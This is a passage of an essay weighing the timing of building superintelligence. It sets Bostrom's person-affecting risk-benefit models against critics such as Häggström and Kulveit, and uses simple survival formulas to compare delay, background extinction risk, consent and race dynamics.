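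Bostrom warns that pauses can also go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it. These dangers are plausible, but a badly run race could also lead to secrecy, military control and sudden jumps in AI's abilities.

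Better medicine would reduce the number of people who die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that other technology will soon cut age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer superintelligence would then mean fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now. If specialised AI can deliver such treatments, it weakens both the case for hurrying and the case that we need superintelligence at all.

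### Risking extinction to get richer

The economist Charles Jones, who developed the Empty Planet model, studied a different reward, faster economic growth, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asked how long a society should use AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In his main example, the economy grows by 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year.

Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as 10% more consumption outweighs a 1% chance of extinction. As people get richer, an extra 10% matters less to them and they have more to lose. Jones starts from evidence that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. If the value of extra consumption falls slowly (economists call this logarithmic utility), society should use the AI for 40 years. People would become about 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of 33%.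 If the value falls somewhat faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

Nobody knows enough about how people value enormous wealth to choose between these answers. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces death rates. Someone who is already rich has little use for more money but may still want another century of life. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on AI's medical benefits than on the wealth it would create.

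### Counting humanity instead of people

The impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future. On this view, one person's death is very different from human extinction, because someone who dies at 80 loses everything but humanity goes on. The background risk then includes only extinction or permanent collapse, and ordinary deaths no longer give a reason to hurry.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let h be the background risk per year. Let the transition risk start at p0 and fall at a rate k as safety research advances. If people launch after t years, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

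S(t) = e^(−ht) · (1 − p0 · e^(−kt))

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. Suppose the transition risk has fallen to p. Waiting slightly longer costs h(1 − p), because a disaster might happen first to a humanity that would otherwise have survived the launch. It gains kp, because the launch gets safer. The two are equal when

p = h / (h + k)

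People should wait if the transition risk is above this level and launch if it is below. If h is 0.1% a year and k is 5%, the level is about 2%. A transition risk that starts at 20% takes about 46 years to fall that far. Humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then about 94%, compared with 80% if people launch at once.

Counting ordinary deaths as part of the background risk raises h to 2.5% a year, and the transition risk at which people should launch rises to 33%. The transition risk is already below that, at 20%, so they should launch immediately. This is 46 years earlier than when the calculation counts only the death of humanity, although both calculations use the same danger from AI and the same rate of safety research.

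Bostrom's model gives the same rule when life after success is extremely good. He finds that people should launch once the transition risk falls below h/(h + k), where h is now the ordinary death rate plus the discount rate.

On the impersonal view, with the same 20% transition risk and the same k, launching immediately would be best only if the background risk were at least 1.25% a year. That adds up to about a 71% chance of extinction in a century, far above Ord's estimate. The best length of delay is much less certain, because nobody knows k. It is about 79 years if k is 1% a year and about 18 years if k is 20%.

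Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) made a famous case for patience from the impersonal view, calculating that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 paper leaves the impersonal view to future work, which he says may never get done.

The model also assumes a successful launch would end the background risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, found five speakers who expect superintelligence to solve existential threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Others hope machines will carry life beyond Earth, so no single disaster could destroy all of it. The case for hurrying would be weaker if a superintelligence removed only part of the danger or helped people invent new weapons.

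### Is standing still as bad as extinction?

Some people who care most about future generations think abstaining would be a catastrophe even if nobody died early. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and in 2013 Bostrom listed permanent stagnation as a type of existential risk. Advanced AI might be the only way to settle other star systems or support vastly more good lives than Earth can, so a civilisation that never built it might survive for a long time but achieve very little of what it could have.

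Suppose the best future is worth a million units and a permanently stagnant one is worth one. Compared with the best future, extinction would lose a million units and stagnation would lose 999,999, so anyone who accepts these numbers should fear the two almost equally.

The argument works only if the stagnation is permanent. People who wait 46 years can still build superintelligence afterwards, but extinction is irreversible. The argument also assumes that failing to create vast numbers of happy people is a loss comparable to the death of everyone alive, which many people reject. And it assumes that only superintelligence would lead to such a future, which nobody can know.

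Still, a ban might become permanent by accident, and the timing model can include this risk. Suppose each year of waiting brings a 0.5% chance that humanity gives up superintelligence forever, and that giving it up is as bad as extinction. The total background risk then rises from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and the best delay falls from 46 years to about 12. The risk of permanent stagnation is a reason to avoid open-ended bans, but on these figures it isn't a reason to launch now.

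### Children, consent and future people

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving out what people want. Many people care about future generations, but Bostrom's calculation counts only the well-being of people alive today. Häggström expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth taking to live to 1,000, would not even say 1% and would think the question was crazy.

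Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar objection on LessWrong. He argued that people want their children to have happy lives, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense, and that the model measures none of these. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so they might roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world, and agreed that the wish for the world to continue needed a separate analysis.

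People's concern for their children and their concern for their parents may cancel out, but the wish for humanity to continue has no such counterpart because very few people want it to end. Even a weak wish of this kind makes a large difference. One LessWrong commenter reran Bostrom's basic model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away. People would still expect to live about 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the chance of killing everyone would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

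Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting view itself. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth but thinks it deserves some weight alongside others. He also thinks governments come closer to serving living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist.

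The evidence on what people value is mixed. Another commenter cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people asked the simplest version of the question did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. More did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. Governments plan for nuclear waste that will outlast everyone now alive, though they spend much more on present needs.

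Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A heart patient who chooses to have an operation risks only her own life, while whoever launches a superintelligence would risk everyone's. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's people should consent before anyone launches one. He calls Bostrom's silence on this "shockingly elitist".

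In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that working out the risks and benefits can help people decide without settling who should decide. A doctor's advice also helps a patient decide, but the doctor still needs the patient's permission to proceed. Bostrom could add that a ban also affects people who never agreed to it, including dying people who would gladly take the risk. But a dying person can usually take an experimental drug without endangering others, whereas taking the risk of a singularity would endanger other people too. The American polls give little sign that a majority would agree to move quickly.

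One critic pointed out that average life expectancy would be the same whether the launch had a 97% chance of killing everyone or was certain to kill 97% of people, if survivors lived 1,400 years in either case. Most people would find the second launch monstrous, yet it is better for humanity's survival because the survivors could have children. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology develop, and that his later models do not rely on the simple average. Both replies are fair, but they mean that a gain in average life expectancy can't justify a launch by itself.

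The discussion also raised the possibility that people would survive in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the machines. If this has a 20% chance of happening and is as bad as 1,400 years of ordinary life are good, the highest tolerable risk of extinction in Bostrom's simplest model falls from 97% to 57%.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up an excuse, so that if anyone objects to the policy, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does state that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and philosophers often explore views they don't hold. But Bostrom also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without limiting that claim to the person-affecting view, so Häggström has reason to worry about how politicians would read the analysis.

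### Who would choose the date?

All these models assume somebody can choose when to launch. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares developers racing each other with a planner who cares about everyone's welfare. The planner would launch only when the expected gain exceeded the expected harm from catastrophe. In a race, the developers who worry most about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry, because they believe their rivals are less careful. Their haste makes catastrophe more likely.

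A government might also launch too early because it cares mostly about its own survival. If it put its chance of losing a major war or being overthrown at 1% a year, then in the timing model it would launch once the transition risk fell to about 17%. That takes less than four years if the risk starts at 20% and k is 5%, whereas humanity as a whole would do better to wait 46 years. Better safety research could even bring the launch forward, if it made the risk low enough for such a government to accept but still far too high for everybody else.

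None of this makes an early launch a good idea. If competition would otherwise force one, the useful remedies are agreements to slow down together, ways to check that rivals keep them, and safety research that produces usable results before the first launch.

### Better odds are not necessity

Suppose a man has a 10% chance of dying from an untreated illness and a 3% chance of dying from the operation that cures it. He should have the operation, but he would probably survive without it. Building superintelligence could likewise be the better choice without being necessary.

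Bostrom reminds us that everyone will die, but humanity has outlived every previous generation. Ordinary deaths are also not decline in the sense of premise 1, since people can keep getting better at solving problems as each generation replaces the last. His argument gives people now alive a strong personal reason to want superintelligence, but it doesn't show that humanity needs it.

The background risk is a better basis for the necessity claim. If that risk is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the next century without superintelligence, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. Any constant annual risk, however small, eventually makes extinction nearly certain, so something has to reduce it if humanity is to survive in the long run.

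Superintelligence might reduce the risk, but people might also reduce it themselves. If they halved it every 50 years, humanity would have about a 93% chance of surviving indefinitely. Launching superintelligence immediately would then improve humanity's chances only if the transition risk were below about 7%. Bostrom cites earlier work in which Jones argued that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, so such a fall in risk is at least possible.

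Bostrom expects the background risk to rise instead, as people invent other powerful technologies. If it started at 0.1% a year and doubled every 50 years, humanity would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving two centuries. That would make the case for building superintelligence much stronger, though people might still do better to spend some decades making it safer first.
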